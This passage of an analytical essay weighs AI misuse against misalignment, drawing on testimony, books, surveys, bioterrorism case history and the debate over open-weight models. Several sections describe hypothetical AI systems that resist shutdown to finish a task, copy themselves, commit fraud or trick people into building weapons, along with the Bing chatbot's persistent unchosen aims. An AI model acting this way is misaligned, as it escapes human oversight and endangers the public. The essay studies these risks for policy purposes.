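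These are good reasons to think that security agencies could cope with misalignment if they chose to look for it. But they don't make the agencies' current emphasis on misuse stronger evidence for ranking it above misalignment, and a habit of looking for adversaries could also do damage. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down part of the country's power grid. Without a reliable signature to distinguish an accident from an attack, officials who expect an enemy may blame Russia, and they would have to decide within hours how to respond.

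## Researchers who rank misalignment first or decline to rank, and what surveys show

Some of the best-known AI researchers worry first about AI systems themselves, whereas security agencies start with human enemies. Two of these researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified alongside Dario Amodei at the Senate hearing of 25 July 2023 and spent much more of their testimony than he did on how people might lose control of AI. Bengio, at least, was as explicit as Amodei that terrorists could use AI.

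### Bengio, Russell and Hinton

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He once expected human-level AI to take a few decades to a century, but by 2023 he thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he described three ways in which such systems could do great harm. People could use them as weapons. A system could do harm that its users never intended, for example by giving officers a subtly wrong recommendation in a nuclear crisis. Or people could lose control of a system whose goal required it to keep running.

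He argues that the first and last of these dangers both arise because an AI system's skill at reaching goals is separate from the goals themselves. A criminal can exploit this by giving a capable system a harmful goal, often just by typing new instructions. Even a well-meaning user cannot specify a goal completely. Bengio compares this to a contract, which can't cover every circumstance, so a supplier can keep to the letter of it and still cheat the customer.

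A very capable system that is given a task may resist being switched off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. This could happen even if nobody designed it to preserve itself. Developers usually fix loopholes like this only after a system has exploited them, and Bengio feared that with a superhuman system the first failure might already do too much harm. He thought loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", which is close to the two to three years that Amodei gave at the same hearing for large-scale biological attacks.

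Bengio doesn't rank these dangers. He says he is "most concerned" by all three, and his conclusion mentions intentional and unintentional catastrophe in the same sentence. He comes closest when he calls for a worldwide treaty against rogue AI because the future of all humanity is at stake, a phrase he doesn't use about terrorists. But his examples of misuse include a "highly lethal and virulent pathogen", so this is only a hint that he thinks loss of control would do more harm.

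He also argues from the burden of proof. He says nobody can guarantee that a superhuman AI system with internet access and a bank account would be unable to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, hire people and design a weapon, so he favours caution. This is a good argument for precautions, but it can't establish which danger is greater, because nobody can guarantee that a terrorist with an AI system would fail either.

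Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is closer to putting misalignment first. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the senators that he had spent a decade on the single problem of how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He wrote that achieving AGI would risk catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, because nobody knows how to control it.

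Russell thought that language models made the problem harder, because they might be forming goals that nobody could discover. Developers train these models to imitate human writing, and people write for a purpose, such as selling a product, winning an election or persuading someone to marry them. A model that learns to imitate the words may also learn to pursue the purposes, and something in a conversation can then trigger one of them. His example is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes, but the chatbot kept returning to its love for him.

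The example shows that a system can pursue an aim that neither its developer nor its user chose. It is weaker evidence of a lasting plan to take power. Russell says that a model's goals needn't be consistent, and that it might argue for opposite conclusions with different users. He was also unsure how capable the systems of the time were. His research group had shown that an average player could beat a Go program rated far above the best human by playing in an unusual style.

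Russell mentions misuse only briefly, noting in his account of how chatbots work that training with human feedback makes them less likely to help with biological weapons but doesn't stop them entirely. Russell (2023) returned to the problem of control that December in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, at the same Senate forum where Andrew Ng called fears of catastrophe overhyped. Russell's research and warnings about extinction suggest that he considers misalignment the greater danger, but he doesn't compare it with misuse in the July testimony.

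Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI, separates misuse from loss of control by timing. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he described surveillance by authoritarian governments, fraud by criminals and the creation of new viruses as short-term risks. He then described the longer-term threat of losing control to digital beings more intelligent than people, which was the only danger he called existential.

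In his testimony, Bengio reports that Hinton expects AI systems to overtake people, partly because many connected computers can learn from different data at the same time and pool the results. A system can also be copied or kept running almost indefinitely, while a human brain ages. If Hinton is right, this advantage will keep growing. A terrorist with an AI system would still be dangerous, but the system itself could eventually be more dangerous than anyone who uses it.

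### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, clearly rank misalignment above misuse. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no builder, whether a terrorist, a dictator or a careful company, could control a superintelligence, so keeping it from bad people would not save anyone.

Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thought the most likely outcome was "literally everyone on the planet dying". Someone who believes this will rank misalignment first by expected harm, almost regardless of how much harm they expect from terrorism. They can also accept that misuse will come sooner and still think it matters much less.

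MIRI took this case to Congress in December 2023. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) gave his reasons for expecting people to lose control of the future to very capable AI. He told the forum that these systems would be so different from earlier ones that governments couldn't use "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years".

The argument depends on power being useful for almost any goal. Amodei objected in his January 2026 essay that AI systems don't pursue a single narrow goal. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals doesn't matter, and that writers use one goal only to make the reasoning easier to follow. A machine with the goals of making paperclips and staples would divide the world's steel between them, and would have no more reason to leave any for hospitals than a machine with only one of those goals.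 Additional goals protect people only if human welfare is one of them, in the right form and with enough weight.

This answers Amodei's objection, but the argument still holds only if the system pursues its goals without restraint. Money is useful for almost any human goal too, yet few people rob banks. Fear of the police explains some of this, and it wouldn't restrain a system stronger than any police force. But many people also think robbery is wrong, and developers are trying to train AI systems to have similar scruples. One of the main points in dispute is whether these scruples would survive in a system much more capable than its developers, and experiments on weaker systems can't settle it.

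Critics also doubt that a rogue AI system could kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared making a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a system could trick a person into doing the work for it; scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run.

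Xing's objection also applies to misuse, since a terrorist with an AI system would face the same difficulties in the laboratory. But the terrorist wants the weapon to work, while the person in Larsen's scenario doesn't know what he is making and might stop if he found out.

By September 2026 some researchers at the leading companies were giving similar warnings. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If Christiano is right, people can't justify ranking misuse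 first on the grounds that misalignment is a distant problem.

### Mowshowitz's criticism of Amodei

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay was useful for readers new to the subject but weakest where Amodei criticised people more worried than he is. Mowshowitz considered the passage about a single narrow goal a clear "strawman". He also objected to Amodei's warning against "doomerism" and quasi-religious thinking, which he thought lowered the status of those more worried people without answering their arguments.

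The complaint about the single goal is fair, but it affects Amodei's conclusions less than one might expect, because he also describes a more moderate argument that he finds plausible. Some AI behaviour will be coherent and persistent, some will be destructive, and the combination could threaten humanity's existence. Mowshowitz calls this an "extremely modest and obvious claim". They agree that AI could escape human control but disagree about how likely this is and how much people should give up to prevent it.

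Mowshowitz also dislikes the term "autonomy risks", which he thinks sounds too civilised for events in which AI takes over or everyone dies. Such wording can influence how people rank risks, since most readers can picture a terrorist with a plague, but "autonomy" might suggest a minor robot malfunction.

Mowshowitz's most important objection is that Amodei mostly discusses what the "country of geniuses" could do at roughly its initial level of ability. Mowshowitz expects these systems to improve AI itself very quickly, along with robots and other technology, so that people would soon be past the point of no return. This affects how misuse compares with misalignment, because a terrorist matters a great deal if AI continues to need human help, but much less if it improves until human help makes no difference.

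Mowshowitz also sees a danger in misuse. He argues that if an AI system could take over the world, anyone who controlled it could too. His concern about misalignment doesn't depend on expecting powerful AI sooner than Amodei does, since he put the chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10%.

He also quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint that AI companies reverse the burden of proof. Stewart argues that a company should have to show that its project won't destroy the world, but that the companies instead demand definitive proof that it will. Bengio took much the same position in his testimony. Putting the burden on the company is reasonable for a dangerous experiment, and it could justify strict precautions even if misalignment were less likely than misuse.

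### Those who decline to rank

Other researchers think comparing misuse with misalignment is a mistake, or at least unhelpful. Richard Ngo would drop the distinction for most purposes. He adds in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that "misalignment" covers situations as varied as those "misuse" covers. A misaligned system might be on a single server in the Bahamas, on the servers of a company with a million users, or in use throughout a major army.

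He thinks it matters more whether a threat comes from a small group or a large one. He didn't want AI safety to split into two camps, one worried about AI spreading too widely and the other about a few organisations controlling it. But his proposal replaces one comparison with another, since someone dividing a budget between preventing terrorism and preventing coups would still need to decide which is worse.

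Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both misuse and misalignment severe dangers. They point out that alignment can make misuse easier. This also makes any fixed ranking of the two unreliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first AGI systems will be aligned with their users. If they are misaligned, the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. If they are aligned, nobody loses control of them, but there is a 10% chance that someone uses them to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 10% from misalignment and 5% from misuse.

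Now suppose that researchers raise the chance of alignment to 90%. The risk from misalignment falls to 2%, while the risk from misuse rises to 9%. The total has fallen from 15% to 11%, so the work was worth doing, but misuse is now the larger risk. Two people could disagree about which risk is greater solely because one is more optimistic about alignment research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore recommend methods that could help with both problems, including ways to control AI systems whether or not they are aligned.

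In their 2026 scientific review, Bengio and colleagues put misuse and loss of control in separate categories and don't rank them. They acknowledge in the conclusion that the more than 100 experts who contributed differ on how severe the risks may become. A ranking would have required agreement on severity, so its absence doesn't mean that the experts consider the two dangers equal.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

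Surveys might show the views of more researchers than the few who testify to senators or write books. The largest come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), her team invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people with working email addresses.

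In one survey question, 1,345 of the respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Next were manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people (73%), and worsening inequality (71%). None of the top five scenarios was about misaligned AI.

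The AI researchers rated how much concern each scenario deserved, and a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. More of them were concerned about deepfakes than about an engineered plague, though hardly anyone thinks deepfakes will kill more people. Their answers therefore don't show that they rank misuse first.

Counting how many people are concerned also leaves out how concerned they are. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 73 worry about engineered viruses and 55 about misalignment. If the 73 each give a 2% chance of a virus disaster and the rest give zero, the average is about 1.5%. If the 55 each give a 10% chance of a misalignment disaster and the rest give zero, the average is 5.5%. More researchers worry about viruses, but the group's average estimate for misalignment is nearly four times as high. If they also think a misalignment disaster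 would kill more people, the difference in expected harm is even larger.

Support for slowing AI down doesn't show whether someone ranks misuse or misalignment first either. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might want this because they fear that AI will escape control, or because they think hospitals and power companies need time to prepare for hackers.

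AI Impacts also asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. It put three versions of the question to different people in 2023 and asked about the same outcome again in December 2024.

| What would cause extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances (2023) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI (2023) | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
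| Future AI advances, within 100 years (2023) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI (December 2024) | 1,489 | 10% | 18% |

The first two rows can't be used to estimate the risk from misuse. The first covers every way in which AI could cause extinction, and the second covers only loss of control, so subtracting the second from the first should give the share that comes from everything else, mostly misuse. But the median for loss of control is 10%, twice the 5% median for all causes together, so the subtraction gives minus 5%.

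Each person answered only one version, so this can happen without anyone being inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine, so people gave it a higher figure. If a few words can double the median, the survey can't reliably show how much of the danger researchers attribute to misuse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey's published paper, similarly finds that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording.

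Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most researchers thought the risk was a concern. That justifies asking the question, but the answers don't show which mechanism respondents had in mind. A researcher who expects a terrorist's virus and one who expects a rogue AI system could give the same figure.

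The later survey has the same limitation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the results of the December 2024 questionnaire. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, while a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The median of 10% shows that many researchers take an AI catastrophe seriously, but not whom or what they expect to cause it.

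The answers also predate the AI incidents of 2026, so a researcher who ranked misuse first in December 2024 might not do so now.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts from many countries about 24 risks in three rounds, with one category for weapons and cyberattacks and another for misalignment.

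The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. If governments and companies carried on as before, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance and misalignment about 17%. If governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 9%. Misuse ranks slightly higher in both cases, but the study's margin of error for the 21% estimate runs from about 15% to nearly 28%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment.

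These probabilities are high partly because "catastrophic" includes disasters much smaller than a great war or pandemic. The term covers any event that causes more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count the same as human extinction. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year, according to the study. The low threshold probably favors misuse, since an attack on banks could easily cause large losses without killing anyone.

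The short period probably also makes misuse rank higher. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI at roughly 3% this century. That is far higher than the estimates for 2030, even though extinction is a much stricter test than 800 million deaths. The forecasters apparently expected most of the danger to come after 2030, which a five-year question would miss. However, their figure doesn't separate misuse from misalignment.

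The categories in the Delphi study overlap as well. The experts gave their highest probability, 21.5%, to "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, hacking or designing weapons. This category includes harm by malicious people, by misaligned systems, and by systems that fail, so unknown shares of the 21.5% belong to misuse and to misalignment. "Power centralization", at 18%, includes some seizures of power that would count as misuse, but also an unfair distribution of wealth that could arise without anyone planning it.

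Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so different people may have rated weapons and misalignment. Specialists often choose a subject because they think it is important, so the difference of 4 percentage points might reflect who studies each risk as much as how large it is.

A separate question avoided this problem by letting every expert choose three main concerns from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 27% of experts chose them, and misalignment was again outside the top five. But disinformation came third, which suggests many experts weren't thinking mainly about mass death.

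The study also has some bearing on which danger deserves effort first. Practical precautions lowered the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and by 8 for misalignment, so the experts apparently thought such precautions would help almost equally with both. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, since they don't think practical precautions could make a superintelligence safe. The comparison is rough because the researchers deliberately left the precautions vague. One expert may have imagined better screening of orders for genetic material, and another a law against releasing untested models.

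## Where the three groups disagree with one another

The sceptical researchers, the company leaders and the security analysts all worry about people misusing AI, but they worry about different attackers and recommend different laws. Members of each group also disagree with one another, so the table names individuals where only some members hold a view.

| | Sceptical researchers | AI company leaders | Security analysts and officials |
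|---|---|---|---|
| What AI they expect, and when | Narayanan and Kapoor: steady progress, with effects spread over decades | Amodei: AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, perhaps by 2027 or 2028. Hassabis: AGI around 2030 | Most give no date |
| Who the attacker is | Criminals, terrorists and states at cyberwar | Amodei: lone individuals who want destruction, and governments that want power. Hassabis: anyone from individuals to rogue nations | Matheny: hostile governments. Schmidt: governments and terrorists |
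| Which weapon they fear | LeCun: scams and misinformation. Marcus: nuclear war or a pathogen | Amodei: biological weapons, with hacking more immediate by June 2026. Hassabis: cyberattacks on energy and water | Cyber weapons and biological weapons |
| Whether they think misalignment possible | LeCun dismisses an AI takeover. Ng thinks accidental extinction vanishingly unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative | Yes | Few discuss it. Schmidt and Kyle take it seriously |
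| What policy they draw | Narayanan and Kapoor: resilience and wide access to AI | Amodei: compulsory tests, and no advanced chips for China. Hassabis: "smart regulation" | Matheny: tracking of chips, more intelligence work and biodefence |

### Who would attack

Organised groups such as cults have more money than Amodei's lone individuals and less to lose than Matheny's hostile governments. All three kinds of attacker have used chemical or biological weapons, or are strongly suspected of it.

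The best-known lone attackers had unusual skill. Amodei cites Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician turned bomber who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He argues that even these men couldn't make or obtain a contagious agent. That is a doubtful explanation for the use of anthrax, because the sender may not have wanted an epidemic. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the sender could choose the targets, which would have been impossible with a contagious disease.

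The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. Righetti also estimates that al-Qaeda spent about $900,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000. Aum's weapons programmes therefore cost more than $4 million for each person the sarin killed, compared with about $300 per death for al-Qaeda's plot, so a group that simply wanted to kill had little reason to copy Aum.

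Governments have spent similar or much larger sums. Righetti's figures for biological weapons programmes are about $30 million for South Africa, $80 million for Iraq, $700 million for the United States and $35 billion for the Soviet Union. The larger programmes had the scientists and laboratories that lone attackers lack, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why states have seldom used these weapons. CNAS (2024) says states seldom use them because they are unwieldy and imprecise. It considered large-scale state attacks unlikely in the near term, despite the State Department's concerns about North Korea, Iran, Russia and China.

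Fear of retaliation may also hold states back. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, and its victims had no such weapons to retaliate with. This is consistent with deterrence, though one case can't establish the point.

The small number of attempts therefore means something different for each kind of attacker. Righetti reports that the usual explanation for individuals and groups is technical difficulty, which also discourages people from trying. If so, past attempts are a poor guide to how many people would try if the work became easier. Aum's record suggests that organised groups might respond especially strongly to such a change, since they can weigh their options and choose another weapon.

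For states, AI matters more if it weakens their reasons for restraint. If investigators can't tell who carried out an AI-assisted attack, as Matheny warned, a government has less reason to fear retaliation. Amodei adds that advances in biology might one day let attackers target people of a particular ancestry, which would remove some of the imprecision that now makes biological weapons unattractive to armies.

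Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimated the danger from lone attackers, meaning up to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. He combined the number of people able to make a dangerous virus, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the authorities would stop them, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. His central estimate was a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. If AI coached people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, the estimate rose to about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade.

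These figures are very uncertain. The higher one ranges from 0.15%, which is the central estimate without AI coaching, to about 13%. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their typical estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

One of Righetti's assumptions conflicts with Amodei's argument. Amodei suspects that people skilled enough to start a plague are less likely than others to want to. Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are about ten times as likely to try as people with only a first degree in science or engineering. His estimate of the risk still rises with AI because he counts about 20 million of these graduates and assumes AI would raise the share able to make a virus from 1% to 11%, or from 200,000 people to 2.2 million. He also doubles the share of graduates who would try. Amodei's conclusion could therefore still hold even if he is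 wrong about the personalities of skilled people, as long as AI gives the ability to enough others.

### Whether developers should release open-weight models

A lone attacker can't afford to train an advanced AI model, so he has to use somebody else's. Once he has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't filter the answers or close his account.

At the Senate hearing of July 2023, Amodei said that the growth of open-source models was on "a very dangerous path" and that a model released without controls was "entirely out of your hands", according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. His written testimony listed "uncontrolled release" beside theft as a way for dangerous models to leave American control. The other two witnesses were also worried. Bengio wanted the government to define which future models needed careful evaluation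 before release, and Russell suggested that open-source developers might have to accept legal liability.

By November 2023, people had repeatedly cited biological weapons as a reason for caution about open-source AI, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and others argued that regulators should ask about "marginal risk", meaning how much open models add to the danger of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. If a terrorist could learn the same thing from a search engine, withholding the model would achieve little.

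*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the six steps of their method. An analyst describes the attack, then works out how large the risk would be without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then gathers evidence of how much risk the open model adds, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and Bommasani examined existing studies of open models in this way and found the evidence lacking in many cases.

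Kapoor and Bommasani asked for more research and expected the risk to change as AI models and society's defences changed. They rightly don't treat weak evidence of a danger as evidence that the danger is small. But people can still disagree about what their method should compare an open model with. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of success with a search engine, 4% with a closed model whose safeguards it can sometimes evade, and 5% with an open model. The open model adds 3 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only 1 compared with the closed model.

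The comparison gets harder when models improve in small steps. If each new open model adds half a percentage point of risk over the last one, a regulator could approve ten in a row because each increase seems harmless. Together they would add 5 points, which the regulator might never have accepted all at once. Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but someone also has to track the total.

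Kapoor and Bommasani cited automated searches for software flaws as a case where experience showed low marginal risk, but events since 2024 have weakened that example. By June 2026 Amodei considered hacking the most immediate danger because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Mythos isn't an open-weight model, so it doesn't show that open release is dangerous, but it suggests that earlier tools are a poor guide to how much risk a far more capable model could add.

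In their Knight Institute essay of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that open-weight models were only months behind the most capable closed ones. They concluded that restricting leading models would give governments a few months at most, which they should use to prepare. But Amodei could conclude from the same fact that the case for preventing downloads is stronger, because the filters on Claude won't stop a terrorist who can soon download an equally capable model.

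Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case if the open model comes from abroad, because an American law can't bind a Chinese developer and a terrorist needs only one copy of the model. Their case is weaker if they mean that a delay of a few months is of little use. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, if their customers install the fixes, but few countries could rebuild their defences against epidemics so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

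Beliefs about misalignment also affect the dispute over open models, even when the immediate argument is about terrorists. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list open releases among the policies that would help if AI remains a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend such policies cautiously and say governments should be ready to change course. But a government that stops future releases still can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. Their support for open models therefore depends partly on misalignment remaining a distant problem.

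### Where the defence belongs

Governments and companies can try to stop misuse by building safeguards into the AI model, by controlling who gets the technology, or by stopping attackers when they seek materials or reach a target. Anderljung and Hazell made an early case for acting on the models themselves in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), arguing that some capabilities would warrant targeted restrictions, possibly including limits on who can use certain models.

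Narayanan and Kapoor object that such limits can deprive defenders of useful tools. If a model refuses to look for software flaws, a hospital can't use it to check its own systems, but a determined attacker can still train one that doesn't refuse. They also fear reliance on a few approved models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a weakness in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product that used it.

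Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that widely available AI could help someone kill thousands or millions of people. But she rejects tight control because she thinks seriously enforcing nonproliferation would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging", and she prefers to build resilience.

Nuclear weapons are the usual model for nonproliferation. In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even this effort took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was workable only because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are widely known. Amodei thinks the equivalent is chips and the tools for making them, which he calls "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He is right about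 countries that want to train leading models, but the bottleneck matters much less to someone who wants to run a finished model, which requires far fewer chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of liberty. They are wary of rules that act before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies that didn't cause it, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, though encryption later made online banking possible.

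These are good examples of governments overreaching, but they are a weaker guide to the worst cases. Bomb-making instructions can't start an epidemic. The American government was able to lift its encryption controls once they proved mistaken, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. Someone who expects AI to put millions of lives at risk could accept this history and still support restrictions.

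Downstream defences are vulnerable too, because AI may help attackers get around them. Suppliers of custom-made DNA usually screen orders by comparing them with lists of known dangers. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns that this screening is uneven across the industry and will probably miss agents that AI has designed. It recommends a standard screening system that uses AI. It also recommends that the government's testing centre evaluate biological design tools, which are specialised AI models for work such as designing proteins.

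Other security experts also combine defences in different places. In November 2023 Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, asked senators to require developers to safety-test models that could do significant harm as well as good. He also proposed that a government agency audit the models and report to Congress on what further powers it needed.

The case for several defences is partly arithmetical. Suppose 100 people try to carry out an attack, safeguards in AI models stop 90 of them, and DNA screening stops 80% of the rest. Two get through. If an open-weight model makes those safeguards useless, 20 get through, and if AI also helps them evade screening, all 100 do. The biosecurity experts whom Righetti interviewed similarly said that no single obstacle now stops every attacker and that removing several could multiply the danger. This reasoning supports Amodei's view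 that screening should supplement safeguards in the models, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that governments have neglected the later defences, since those still work when the earlier ones fail.

Software is easier to protect downstream than people are, because a company can write one patch and every customer can install it. But attackers with AI may find flaws faster than people can fix them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues there is no practical way to stop a determined person from turning an open model into a weapon. It proposes defensive AI agents that work inside computer systems, look for misuse and act on their own before the harm spreads.

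AI agents installed to defend important computers could be effective against hackers, but they would be dangerous if they were misaligned. They would need broad access and permission to act without waiting for a person, both of which would be useful to a rogue system. A government's decision to install them therefore depends on how it weighs misuse against misalignment. Software patches and DNA screening help against both, so they don't require that choice.

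People who rank misuse above misalignment can still disagree about what the law should require. Amodei in July 2023 and Narayanan and Kapoor in April 2025 all put misuse ahead of misalignment as a subject for policy. If Congress had proposed a law requiring a licence to release a powerful open-weight model, Amodei would probably have supported it on his 2023 reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor would have opposed it, because they reject both licences for powerful models and bans on open-weight ones.

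Amodei disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about time and enforcement. Amodei's forecast of two to three years left little time to strengthen every hospital, laboratory and supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that any government could keep the technology scarce for long, so they thought controls would delay the problem and distract from the lasting solution. People could hold either position whether or not they thought misuse was worse than misalignment. Bengio, for example, didn't rank misuse first, but he agreed with Amodei in 2023 that powerful models needed careful evaluation before release.

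Security analysts could support either approach. RAND describes AI competition between countries as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. A country that suffers fewer accidents and attacks keeps more of the benefits of AI, so even an official who cares mainly about competing with China has a reason to fund patches and screening.

Some measures, such as better screening of DNA orders, already have support from both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their 2026 essay that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is often agree on transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. At the time, they added, the federal government had not yet taken concrete action on any of these. They suspect that resilience is hard to win support for because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company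 by acting alone.

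## Evidence on whether AI helps people carry out mass-casualty attacks

Amodei wants safeguards on AI models because he thinks a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. The two sides disagree partly about how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than without it, which researchers can measure at least roughly.

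The evidence on biology comes mostly from experiments, since there is no public record of anyone carrying out a biological attack with AI, while the evidence on hacking comes mostly from real attacks. Researchers can isolate the effect of AI in an experiment, but they have to stop well short of making a weapon. Real attacks prove that harm is possible, but nobody can rerun them without AI to see whether the attackers would still have succeeded.

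### How researchers measure uplift

In most uplift trials, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use an AI system and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Everyone gets the same task, experts score the results, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. The internet-only group keeps researchers from crediting AI with information that anyone could find with a search engine.

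Researchers often express uplift as a ratio. If 10% of the internet group succeed and 15% of the AI group do, the uplift is 1.5-fold. But a ratio doesn't show how likely success was without AI. A threefold uplift could raise an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 60%, or from one in a million to three in a million.

The choice of task matters too. Researchers can test written plans cheaply and safely, but a good plan may be useless to someone who can't keep cells alive in a dish. Biologists call such practical skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. Testing it requires a laboratory, several weeks and a harmless substitute for the dangerous organism, so few researchers have tried.

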